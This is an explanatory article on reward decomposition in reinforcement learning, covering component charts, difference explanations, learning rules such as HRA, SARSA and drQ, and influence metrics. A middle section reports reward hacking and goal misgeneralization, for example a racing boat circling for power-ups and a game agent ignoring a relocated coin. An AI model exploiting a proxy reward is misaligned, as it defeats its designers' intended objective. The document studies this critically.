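# How reward components can mislead when they are used to explain an agent's preferences

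## How do reward components explain an agent's choice?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Designers often build it as a sum of named terms, which most researchers call reward components and some call reward types. A driving agent in a simulator, for example, might gain points for speed and lose points for collisions and fuel use. Reward decomposition explains such an agent's choices by giving each action a separate expected score for each component. A person can then see, for instance, that the agent braked because the expected loss from a collision was larger than the expected gain from speed.

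Reward decomposition is a standard tool in explainable reinforcement learning, the field that tries to make agents' decisions understandable to people. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found ten that explain a single action by the reward the agent expects from it. Eight of the ten use reward decomposition. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) presents the method to wireless network engineers. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the code of a controller's reward function and prompts it to rewrite the function with its components separated and to give each a concise name.

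Saulières claims that looking at the type of reward an agent seeks to maximise is "sufficient" to understand its choice of action. This is a strong claim, and how far it holds depends on where the numbers in the bar chart come from and what readers take them to mean.

### Action values

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy, usually written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, so a good agent will accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Most formulations also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted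 value.

The action value, or Q-value, ties the policy to single actions. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for $a$ itself, and the expectation averages over randomness in the environment and the policy. Many agents learn an estimate of Q and then take the action with the highest value. A Q-value depends on both the action and everything the policy does afterward, so the same action can have a high value under one policy and a low value under another.

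Q-values rank the available actions but don't show why one ranks above another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing game in which the agent swerves because swerving has the highest Q-value. Nobody can tell from that number alone whether the swerve brought the car closer to the goal or kept it from hitting an obstacle.

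### From one value to several

Suppose the reward is a sum over a set $C$ of components, $R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a)$. The set can be fairly large. Juozapaitis and colleagues cite the reward for agents in the computer game Dota 2, which adds up more than ten quantities, including net worth, kills, deaths and assists. For Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in which the agent lands a rocket, they separated eight components: a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing safely, one penalty each for fuel used by the main and side engines, and four shaping rewards, which designers add to speed up learning.

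The split carries over from rewards to Q-values. Substitute the sum into the definition of Q. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, so one can regroup the terms by component:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{c} r_{c,t}\Big] = \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{c,t}\Big] = \sum_{c} Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

The component value $Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$ is the total future reward from component $c$ alone that the agent expects after taking action $a$. A component chart shows these values as bars, one for each component.

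The result is exact and needs no assumptions about the environment, but every $Q_c$ must refer to the same policy. The crash and fuel values, for example, must both describe what happens on the course the agent will actually fly. Some learning algorithms violate this condition. The equation also holds for any way of writing $R$ as a sum, whether or not the terms make sense to a person.

Researchers used this structure well before anyone used it for explanation. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made up of subagents, each with its own reward function. Each subagent sends its Q-values to a central arbitrator, which selects the action with the highest summed Q-value. This is the same design as the one above, with the components called subagents.

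### Comparing two actions

In 2018 Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, turned the structure into a form of explanation. They worked on programs in which the programmer leaves certain choices open and lets reinforcement learning fill them in. Such a programmer often knows the natural parts of the reward already, since writing a reward function means thinking about the different ways to earn reward. Erwig and colleagues therefore let programmers tag each reward with its type. To explain why the agent took action $a_1$ and passed over $a_2$, they proposed the reward difference explanation (RDX), a list with one entry for each component:

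$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive entry is an advantage of $a_1$, and a negative entry is a disadvantage. The entries sum to the difference between the two actions' overall Q-values, so the advantages outweigh the disadvantages exactly when $a_1$ has the higher Q-value.

With ten or more components an RDX becomes hard to take in. Erwig and colleagues shortened it to a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. A year later Juozapaitis and colleagues gave the MSX a second half. Write $d$ for the total size of the disadvantages. The positive half is then

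$$\text{MSX}^{+} = \text{the smallest set } M \text{ of components with } \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) > d$$

To find it, one adds up the advantages from the largest downwards and stops as soon as the sum exceeds $d$. The other half shows why each of those advantages is necessary. Let $v$ be the sum of the advantages in $\text{MSX}^{+}$ without the smallest of them. Then

$$\text{MSX}^{-} = \text{the smallest set } M \text{ of components with } \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) > v$$

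Suppose a delivery robot compares route A with route B. The RDX of A over B is speed +5, smoothness +4, tolls +1, safety −6 and fuel −2, so $d$ is 8. Speed alone is less than 8, but speed and smoothness add up to 9, so these two form $\text{MSX}^{+}$. Without smoothness the sum falls to 5, which is less than the safety disadvantage of 6, so safety alone forms $\text{MSX}^{-}$. The explanation tells the reader that A is faster and smoother by enough to make up for being less safe, but it omits tolls and fuel. If A had been better than B on every component, both sets would have been empty.

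Omar Khan, Pascal Poupart and James Black had published a related idea under the same name in 2009. Their version had to show that the best action beat every alternative at once. Erwig and colleagues point out that this often takes a much longer explanation, because an action may beat different alternatives for unrelated reasons.

Erwig and colleagues tested their own version on a small grid, where an agent has 100 steps to collect fruit at fixed locations while lightning strikes at random. Each fruit earns 2 points, and a lightning strike subtracts 1 point and ends the game. The reward had nine components, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. In one state, the agent moved right. Compared with moving up, this had four disadvantages totaling −0.20, but the three largest advantages, all from fruit, totaled 0.22 and outweighed them. When the alternative was moving left, an advantage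 of 0.14 from one fruit outweighed expected losses of about 0.12. Under an optimal policy, one component was enough for the vast majority of action pairs.

This finding is about brevity and comes from a synthetic world. Each component there stands for one fruit in one place, so its name leaves little room for misunderstanding, far less than a name like "safety" does.

This method has an advantage over many other kinds of explanation because it shows the numbers the agent used to make its choice. An agent that learns component values picks its action by adding them up, and the bars in its chart show those values. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that after-the-fact rationalisations can sound plausible and win people's trust without reflecting how the agent decides. With component values, the remaining doubts are about whether the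 numbers are accurate and what they mean.

### The fork example

A small example shows most of what can go wrong later. An agent's reward is the sum of two components, food and danger, with no discounting. The agent first chooses between going right and going left. If it goes right, the episode ends immediately with food 3 and danger −2. If it goes left, it enters a room where it must choose between action X, which gives food 6 and danger −5, and action Y, which gives food 2 and danger 0.

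| Path | Food | Danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then X | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Left, then Y | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The best policy goes left and takes Y. Under that policy the component values of left are food 2 and danger 0. The numbers for X don't affect these values, because the agent will never take X. The RDX of left over right is therefore food 2 − 3 = −1 and danger 0 − (−2) = +2, and the two entries add up to +1, the margin by which left is better. The danger advantage of 2 is larger than the only disadvantage, which is 1, so $\text{MSX}^{+}$ contains danger and $\text{MSX}^{-}$ contains food. In words, the agent goes left because the lower danger outweighs the smaller amount of food.

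A different policy would change this chart even if the reward stayed the same. If the agent always took X in the room, left would have food 6 and danger −5, and the RDX of left over right would be food +3 and danger −3. An agent that chose left would then appear to accept danger for the sake of food.

### What it means to say that an agent "prefers" something

Many people would sum up the fork by saying that the agent prefers safety to food, but that sentence can mean quite different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that "preference" in ordinary speech covers comparative evaluation, prioritisation or favouring, and the ranking of choices.

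Juozapaitis and colleagues use "preference" to mean a ranking of actions. The agent prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$ in state $s$ when $Q(s,a_1)$ is greater than $Q(s,a_2)$. An RDX fits this sense well, and its structure closely parallels a distinction Hausman (2012) draws in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*. A partial evaluation ranks options by one criterion, while a total evaluation takes in everything the agent judges relevant. In his example, Margaret Thatcher might object to government health care on ideological grounds, favour a stronger National Health Service on political grounds, and then have to decide between the two. At the fork, right is better on food and left is better on danger, and the sum of the component values determines which action the agent prefers.

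"The agent prefers safety to food" can also express a stable priority among outcomes. Someone who says a nurse puts safety before speed expects the nurse to do so tomorrow and on another ward. The agent's choice at the fork doesn't justify a similar prediction. Food and danger have equal weight in the reward, so the agent gives up a unit of food only when doing so avoids more than a unit of danger. If the danger on the right shrinks from −2 to −0.5, right wins by 2.5 to 2, with food as its only advantage. A reader of this second chart would say that the agent prefers food to safety. The agent trades food against danger at the same rate in both cases, and only the options differ.

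The two senses are easy to confuse. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports a study that used a Pacman game and a highway environment to test how well people could assess "the agents' preferences". The study measured this by the share of reward components that participants compared correctly. A participant can know which component an agent expects more reward from without knowing what the agent would give up for it in another situation.

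Finally, an explanation can be about what the agent pursues when the reward no longer coincides with its usual correlates. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which the only source of reward was a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that this can happen even when designers specify the goal perfectly, as they did here. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the end" lead to the same actions and rewards, so a chart of expected coin reward from those levels would fit either goal.

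An RDX directly describes only how two actions rank under one policy in one state. One would have to look at the agent's trade-offs across many situations to establish a priority, and test the agent in levels where the coin is not at the end to find out what it pursues.

### Target and evidence

So far, "danger" has meant actual danger. In practice, a component is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of something harder to measure. The intended objective is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not the reward captures it.

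*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward misspecification as any case in which the proxy reward ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. The cause may be a wrong weight on a sensible term or a term that measures the wrong thing.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing worse on the intended objective. A boat in a racing game, for instance, spun in circles to collect power-ups and ignored the race. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. They give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the robot earns reward for the attic alone, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the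 owner gets 1 instead of 2. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen. Hackability only means that a reversal is possible and, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, does not settle whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) ties reward hacking to an actual result, in which optimising the proxy destroys its correlation with the true reward and leaves the true reward lower than under the policy the designers started from.

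Such cases fit Goodhart's law, the general pattern that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. According to Wang and colleagues, a high proxy reward in language model training at first goes together with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. This can do more harm than wasting effort, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur.

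A reward component can therefore fail both as a target for the agent and as evidence for the reader. Suppose the designers of the fork measure danger by counting alarms, and the alarm next to Y is broken. The agent still goes left and takes Y, but it runs into a hazard that the reward doesn't register, so the component has failed as a target. The chart still shows food −1 and danger +2. A reader who takes the danger label literally will conclude that the agent went left to stay safe, so the component has also failed as evidence.

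One failure can occur without the other. A reader who knows that the danger bar counts alarms can read the same chart correctly, and may think of checking the alarms. A chart can also mislead when the reward is perfect. Suppose the alarms work, but the agent estimates the component values of left as food 4 and danger −2, where the correct values are 2 and 0. The two errors cancel, so the total is still 2, the agent still goes left, and its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. But the RDX is now food +1 and danger 0, so the chart shows food as the reason for going left, when only the lower danger justifies that choice.

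## Do the component values describe what the agent will actually do?

Component values depend on what the agent does after the action being evaluated. Its policy keeps changing during training, so a learning algorithm needs an assumption about those later actions. Some algorithms assume behaviour that the finished agent never shows. The agent may still choose well, but the chart of its component values is then based on later actions that it will not take.

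### How an agent learns component values

In the simplest case, the agent keeps a table with one number for each combination of state, action and component. It takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r_c$ for each component and arrives in a new state $s'$. It then moves each number a little way towards a target:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')\,\big]$$

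The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. The target, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of future reward. To compute it, the agent needs $a'$, the action it is assumed to take in $s'$. Juozapaitis and colleagues wrote three algorithms as a single procedure, differing only in how they choose $a'$. All three add up the component values to choose actions, and sometimes act at random to explore.

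### Hybrid reward architecture

The hybrid reward architecture (HRA) uses the action that is best for component $c$ alone:

$$a'_c = \arg\max_{a} Q_c(s',a)$$

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues designed the architecture in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) to speed up learning. The value of one fruit in a maze depends on far fewer things than the value of the whole game, so a network can learn the fruit's value more easily. Their agent beat human performance on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man.

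In the room on the left of the fork, the best action for food is X, so HRA gives left a food value of 6. The best action for danger is Y, so HRA gives left a danger value of 0. No path achieves both values, though each is achievable alone. The RDX of left over right is food +3 and danger +2, so the MSX is empty. Once in the room, the agent takes Y, which has the higher total, and gets food 2, less than the 3 it would have found on the right. Going left was the correct choice, but the chart doesn't show that it meant giving up food.

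*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) attributes the problem to HRA taking the maximum for each component and then adding, when it should add first and then take the maximum. The result is too high whenever no single action is best for every component.

This can make the agent act badly, as well as making its chart misleading. Suppose an agent can wait or collect one of two prizes, each worth 1, and collecting either ends the episode. In HRA, each component's value for waiting is $\gamma$, because it is calculated as if the agent will collect that component's prize next. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values for waiting add up to 1.8, while the value of taking a prize is 1, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They found attractors in a maze game with fruit and ghosts, where an agent with $\gamma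 = 0.9$ went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. With $\gamma = 0.4$, it played almost optimally.

Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledged that acting on HRA's values does not generally give the best policy. They also tried a variant that calculates every component as if the agent moved at random from then on. The components then all refer to the same policy and add up correctly, but the agent doesn't follow that policy. At the fork, this variant values left at 4 for food and −2.5 for danger, the averages of X and Y. The RDX for left over right is +1 for food and −0.5 for danger, so the agent appears to accept danger to get food, when it actually gives up food to avoid danger. This variant performed better than the standard HRA target in a fruit-collecting task, so good performance is weak evidence that a chart is right.

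### Decomposed SARSA

Russell and Zimdars proposed a different rule, in which $a'$ is the action that the agent takes next. This is a version of an older algorithm called SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Under this rule, all components describe the policy that the agent follows during training. Russell and Zimdars showed that the subagents together reach a globally optimal policy with this rule, but not with separate Q-learning, which is the rule HRA uses.

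The difficulty is that the training policy includes exploration. Suppose the agent makes a random choice 20 per cent of the time. In the room, half of those random choices are X, so the agent takes X with probability 0.1 and Y with probability 0.9. The component values of left are then

$$Q_{\text{food}} = 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 6 = 2.4, \qquad Q_{\text{danger}} = 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-5) = -0.5$$

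Designers usually switch exploration off before they deploy an agent. The deployed agent always takes Y, so it never encounters the danger shown as −0.5 in its chart.

Here the error is small and the agent still goes left. But if the danger of X were −50, left would have a danger value of −5 and a total of −2.6, and the agent would go right. That policy would be best for an agent that sometimes slips, but too cautious for one that no longer does. The chart would correctly show that the agent goes right because of danger, but the danger would come from the agent's own random moves in training. This kind of pessimism was visible in the charts shown to participants in one user study.

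Less exploration would shrink the error, but Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that it would also make the values of rejected actions less accurate. An RDX needs those values too, and the agent can learn them only by trying the actions.

### Decomposed Q-learning

Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend decomposed Q-learning (drQ), based on a rule that Jelle Kok and Nikos Vlassis had used for teams of agents in 2004. The algorithm first finds the action with the highest total in the new state and then uses that action for every component:

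$$a' = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a)$$

In the room, this action is Y, so both components of left are based on Y. The agent learns 2 for food and 0 for danger, which is what it will get.

| Rule | Food value of left | Danger value of left | RDX of left over right |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 6 | 0 | food +3, danger +2 |
| HRA, random-policy variant | 4 | −2.5 | food +1, danger −0.5 |
| SARSA, 20% random choice | 2.4 | −0.5 | food −0.6, danger +1.5 |
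| drQ | 2 | 0 | food −1, danger +2 |

All four agents go left and then take Y, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them.

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, under the standard conditions for Q-learning, every component value in drQ converges with probability 1 to its true value under the optimal policy. The agent must update every pair of state and action infinitely often, and its learning rates must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite.

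The usual proof for Q-learning covers only the total. It relies on each update moving the estimates closer to the correct ones, and the component updates in drQ don't do this early in training. For example, if the agent at first overrates X, the food value of left rises towards 6 and later has to fall back to 2. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that after a finite number of updates, the component updates do move the estimates closer. Laroche and colleagues had already studied the same rule under the name "empathic" planning, but their proof concerns the total and requires every component to have access to the full state. A food component with no information about danger could not predict that the agent will take Y.

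The theorem of Juozapaitis and colleagues covers only agents that store their values in a table. Most modern agents use neural networks, in which an update for one state also changes the values of others. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) cites Juozapaitis and colleagues to support training a neural network to predict a separate value for each of an agent's goals and adding up the results. The true values do add up this way, but the theorem does not guarantee that a network will learn them.

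Even when values are stored in a table, the reason given for an agent's choice can depend on how it breaks ties. Suppose the danger of X were −4, so that X and Y both had a total of 2. An agent that always took Y would have an RDX of food −1 and danger +2 for left over right. One that always took X would have food +3 and danger −2, and one that chose at random would have food +1 and danger 0. All three policies are optimal, and each chart is correct for its own policy. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that random tie-breaking makes the learned component values drift towards such a mixture. When the total is a plain weighted sum, the mixture has the same total and the choice stays correct. Vamplew and colleagues also cite evidence that the preferred action changes very often while deep networks train. A network's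 component values could therefore blend several recent policies, even without an exact tie.

### Tests in Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested neural-network versions of all three algorithms. Their first environment, Cliffworld, is a grid with four types of object: cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasure chests. Each type of object has its own reward component. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. The best route goes around the cliffs to the larger treasure.

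Cliffworld is small enough to calculate the correct component values exactly. At intervals during training, Juozapaitis and colleagues calculated the true component values of the agent's current policy and measured how far the learned ones were from them on average. For drQ and SARSA the deviation fell to nearly zero, and both learned the optimal policy. SARSA's deviation was this small even though its agent was still making random moves 10 per cent of the time, so its bias can be small in practice. HRA's deviation stayed large and its policy failed. The networks were linear and received only the agent's position, with one input for each cell, which makes them much like a table. The good result for drQ is therefore close to what the theorem already guaranteed, and is weaker evidence about larger networks.

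HRA's failure was easy to see in the cell directly below the treasure. The agent should have moved up, but it kept moving right, into a wall, until the episode ended. The component chart showed that HRA's treasure values were similar to those of the other algorithms, but that HRA also predicted a gold reward for each of the three actions that didn't end the episode. It calculated the gold component as if the agent would go for the gold next, and the treasure component as if the agent would take the treasure next. Moving up would have ended the episode and with it any chance of gold. The cell therefore acted as an attractor, and the agent never went to get the gold that HRA predicted.

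In Lunar Lander, drQ and SARSA learned to land consistently, while HRA's policy got steadily worse. Its lander either rose out of the frame or toppled over and hit the ground. Shortly before one crash, the RDX showed that the agent favoured doing nothing over firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues attribute the failure to optimising each component separately. HRA computes the fuel value as if the engines could stay off from then on, and the crash value as if they would fire whenever that prevented a crash. As long as a later rescue is still possible, the crash component therefore gives the agent little reason to fire the engines now.

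### A chart can be faithful without being accurate

A chart is faithful if it shows the numbers that determined the agent's choice, and accurate if those numbers match the rewards the agent will receive. HRA's chart is faithful because the agent adds up those values and picks the action with the highest total, but it is not accurate because the values describe a different future for each component.

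A faithful chart helps with debugging even when its predictions are wrong. The phantom gold was a false prediction, but it was also the reason the agent stayed at the wall. Someone who wants to know whether the agent will collect gold needs an accurate chart, and may mistake a faithful one for it. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) warn in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that value estimates represent "an agent's beliefs, not ground truth". Researchers have nevertheless used HRA agents in a user study of component charts.

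*TalkToAgent* is an example of the opposite case. It runs a trained controller forward in a simulator and splits the resulting rewards into components. If the simulator is good, the chart of these components accurately describes what will happen. But the controller never used the separate component values to choose its action, so the chart is not faithful in the sense that a drQ chart is.

### Errors in neural networks

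Even with a correct update rule, a network can learn the wrong component values. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found very large positive HRA values for components that can only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. They traced the error to the optimiser Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting a network's weights. Adam's adaptive step sizes can produce small positive values early in training. These values then enter the targets for later updates, and the error can grow.

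If a component is too high by the same amount for every action, the ranking of the actions stays the same, so the error can leave behaviour unchanged. Vamplew and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation: adding an equal amount to all values never harmed the choices of an agent that used a weighted sum. The error also cancels out of the RDX, which subtracts one action's component values from another's. It would be visible only in the chart of each action's own component values.

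Component values can also be harder to learn than their total. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate their value, to learn a value for each component. The new version did much worse than the original on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Ant's training episodes rarely ended early, so the value networks had few examples of an ending, after which every component's future reward drops to zero. Their predictions for these cases were far off, and the large errors destabilised learning. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the original was less affected because the reward for moving forward and the penalty for moving partly cancel in the total. When they removed early endings, the errors shrank and the performance gap mostly closed. A training method that limits conflicts between components also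 restored performance.

Value estimates tend to be too high, so soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues found that this routine safeguard can introduce another error when it is applied to each component separately. Suppose one network predicts food 5 and danger −3, for a total of 2, and the other predicts food 4 and danger −1, for a total of 3. Taking the lower number for each component gives food 4 and danger −3, a total of 1, which neither network predicted. They got better results by taking all components from the network with the lower total. As with HRA, the error comes from choosing separately for each component instead of once for all of them.

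An algorithm's name is not enough to identify the rule it uses. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes two deep-learning methods with nearly identical formulas. HRA uses each component's own best next action, while RD² uses the jointly best one, as drQ does. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) applies the name "hybrid reward architecture" to robots trained with PPO, an algorithm that normally estimates the value of the current policy, so HRA's mismatch between components need not arise. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also trains one network with a separate output, or head, for each component's future reward.

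Such designs can improve training, but that doesn't show that their predictions are accurate. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained image generators on three rewards and found that separate value heads gave better results on all of them than a single shared head. The comparison measured image quality, so the heads' predictions could still have been wrong in ways that did little harm to training.

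### Checking predictions against returns

The most direct test is to let the agent act, record each component's rewards, and compare their discounted sum, the return, with the component's predicted value. MacGlashan and colleagues did this for a Lunar Lander agent that had learned to land. Most predictions matched the returns well, but near the end of an episode the prediction for the landing bonus stayed flat while the actual return kept rising.

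The cause was the simulator, which waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the bonus. Nothing the agent observes changes during the wait, so the network has to give the same prediction at every step. But the true return rises as the bonus gets closer, because the bonus is discounted less. MacGlashan and colleagues added an input that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving. They trained two new prediction models on 2,000 recorded flights, one with the extra input and one without, and tested them on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. The typical error was 5.61 without the input and 1.05 with it, and the correlation between prediction and return rose from 0.521 to 0.996. The agent had already been landing successfully, so its overall score would not have exposed the fault.

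Training error is a poor substitute for this comparison. It measures the gap between a prediction and a target that also contains a prediction, called the Bellman error, so it can be small when both are wrong. At the fork, for example, HRA's food value of 6 matches its target exactly, so its training error is zero. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Fujimoto and colleagues that the Bellman error is a poor guide to the real error in values when an agent learns from stored data.

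Designers can also rule out impossible values. The crash component in Lunar Lander can never be positive, yet MacGlashan and colleagues saw its predictions waver around zero once the agent had learned to land. They capped the training target at zero,

$$y_{\text{crash}} = \min\big(0,\; r_{\text{crash}} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\big)$$

and added a penalty for positive predictions. The predictions then stayed negative and became easier to interpret, while the agent performed as before. The same constraint would have stopped the positive speed penalties that Juozapaitis and colleagues found. It would not catch HRA's mistake at the fork, where food 6 and danger 0 both have the right sign and are both possible.

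Comparing the values with actual returns would catch that mistake on the first run, when the agent receives a food reward of 2 instead of the predicted 6. It would also expose SARSA's extra danger if the tester switches exploration off. But an ordinary run tests only the actions the agent chooses, and half of every RDX is about an action it rejected. To check the values for going right at the fork, the tester has to force the agent to go right once and then let it follow its own policy. If the environment is random, the tester has to repeat this many times and average the results. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real vehicle the rejected action may be too dangerous to try.

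## When components interact, does a large component value mean that the component matters?

The component with the tallest bar in an agent's chart may not be the main reason for a choice, even if every component value correctly predicts the reward the agent will receive on average. An agent can expect a large reward from something that doesn't affect what it does next.

### Values that every action shares

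A delivery robot chooses between two actions. Action $a$ has the component values delivery 10, battery −1 and safety −1, for a total of 8. Action $b$ has delivery 10, battery −3 and safety 0, for a total of 7. Delivery is by far the largest component of both actions, but it doesn't affect the choice because the robot delivers the parcel either way. If both delivery values rose to 1,000, the robot would still choose $a$.

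The RDX solves this problem because the subtraction removes whatever the two actions have in common. The RDX of $a$ over $b$ is delivery 0, battery +2 and safety −1, so the robot takes $a$ because the battery it saves outweighs the loss in safety. This explanation applies only to the choice between $a$ and $b$. If the robot could also stay at the depot, with a value of 0 for every component, the RDX of $a$ over staying would be delivery +10, battery −1 and safety −1, and delivery would be the only reason to go.

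### Removing a component

Another way to test whether a component matters is to remove it and see whether the agent chooses differently. With the full reward, the agent goes left at the fork and takes Y. If danger is removed from the reward and the agent's later behaviour stays the same, it would still take Y in the room, so left is worth 2, right is worth 3, and the agent goes right. If the agent can plan again, it would take X instead, because it now cares only about food. Left is then worth 6, and the agent still goes left.

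"It went left because of danger" is therefore true if we assume the agent will take Y, since the lower danger is then the only thing that makes left better than right. It is false if it means that an agent indifferent to danger would have gone right, because that agent would also go left, to get the food from X. Removing food doesn't change the first choice either, since an agent that cares only about danger goes left and takes Y. Each component is enough on its own to send a replanning agent left, so someone who removed them one at a time and looked only at the first choice would conclude that neither matters.

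The version with fixed later behaviour describes a rather odd agent, one that ignores danger for a single decision while knowing that it will care about danger again at the next. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) make a similar distinction between hiding a feature, such as the agent's position, in one state and hiding it in every state.

They also show what goes wrong when an explanation leaves out the change in behaviour. In one small grid, moving north was the best action everywhere, so knowing the vertical coordinate could not help the agent. Yet a method that looked only at the agent's value predictions gave that coordinate a contribution of −0.5 in one state. The same method made the opposite error in noughts and crosses. Two squares showed the agent that it had to block its opponent, but the method gave every square a contribution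 of zero, because an optimal player always draws against an optimal opponent and the predicted value was therefore the same whatever was on the board. In both cases the method measured how a prediction changes, assuming that the agent keeps acting as before.

### The influence metric

MacGlashan and colleagues turned the removal test into a number, which they call influence. They worked with continuous actions, such as the force on each joint of a robot, where there are too many alternatives to compare one by one. The optimal influence of component $c$ in state $s$ is the distance between the action of the best policy and the action of the policy that would be best without $c$:

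$$I^{*}_c(s) = \lVert \pi^{*}(s) - \pi^{*}_{\neg c}(s) \rVert$$

This is removal with replanning. It is expensive, because finding $\pi^{*}_{\neg c}$ means training a new agent for every component. The one-step version keeps the current policy's component values and leaves $c$ out of the sum for the present choice only:

$$I^{\pi}_c(s) = \Big\lVert \arg\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \arg\max_a \sum_{j \neq c} Q^{\pi}_j(s,a) \Big\rVert$$

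This removes a component while keeping later behaviour fixed. The fork has only two actions, so we can score a changed choice as 1 and an unchanged choice as 0. Danger then has a one-step influence of 1 and an optimal influence of 0.

MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the idea with three components and a two-dimensional action. Component 2 has a high influence because without it the agent would move towards the action that is best for component 1. Component 1 has a low influence because component 2 outweighs it. Component 3, like delivery in the robot example, adds a large value but has a low influence because its value is almost the same for every action.

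For their experiments they simplified the metric once more. Instead of finding the best action with and without a component, they compared the directions in which each total would push the current action $\bar a$. With equal weights and a step size $\lambda$, the difference reduces to the slope of the component's own value:

$$I_c(s) = \lambda \,\lVert \nabla_{\bar a} Q^{\pi}_c(s,\bar a) \rVert$$

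Dividing by the sum over all components gives each one's fractional influence.

The simplification can change the answer. Suppose a car picks a steering angle $a$, with a speed value of $-(a-10)^2$ and a safety value of $-9a^2$. The best angle for the total is 1. Removing safety would move the best angle to 10, a change of 9, and removing speed would move it to 0, a change of 1. The one-step metric therefore gives safety 90 per cent of the influence. But the slopes cancel at the optimum, where the speed slope is +18 and the safety slope is −18, so the slope version gives each component 50 per cent. This happens whenever only two components vary with the action and the agent has found the exact optimum, however much the effects of removing them differ. In practice a trained agent is seldom exactly at the optimum, and most rewards have more than two components, so the shares do differ, but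 they are still a rough guide to what would happen if a component were removed.

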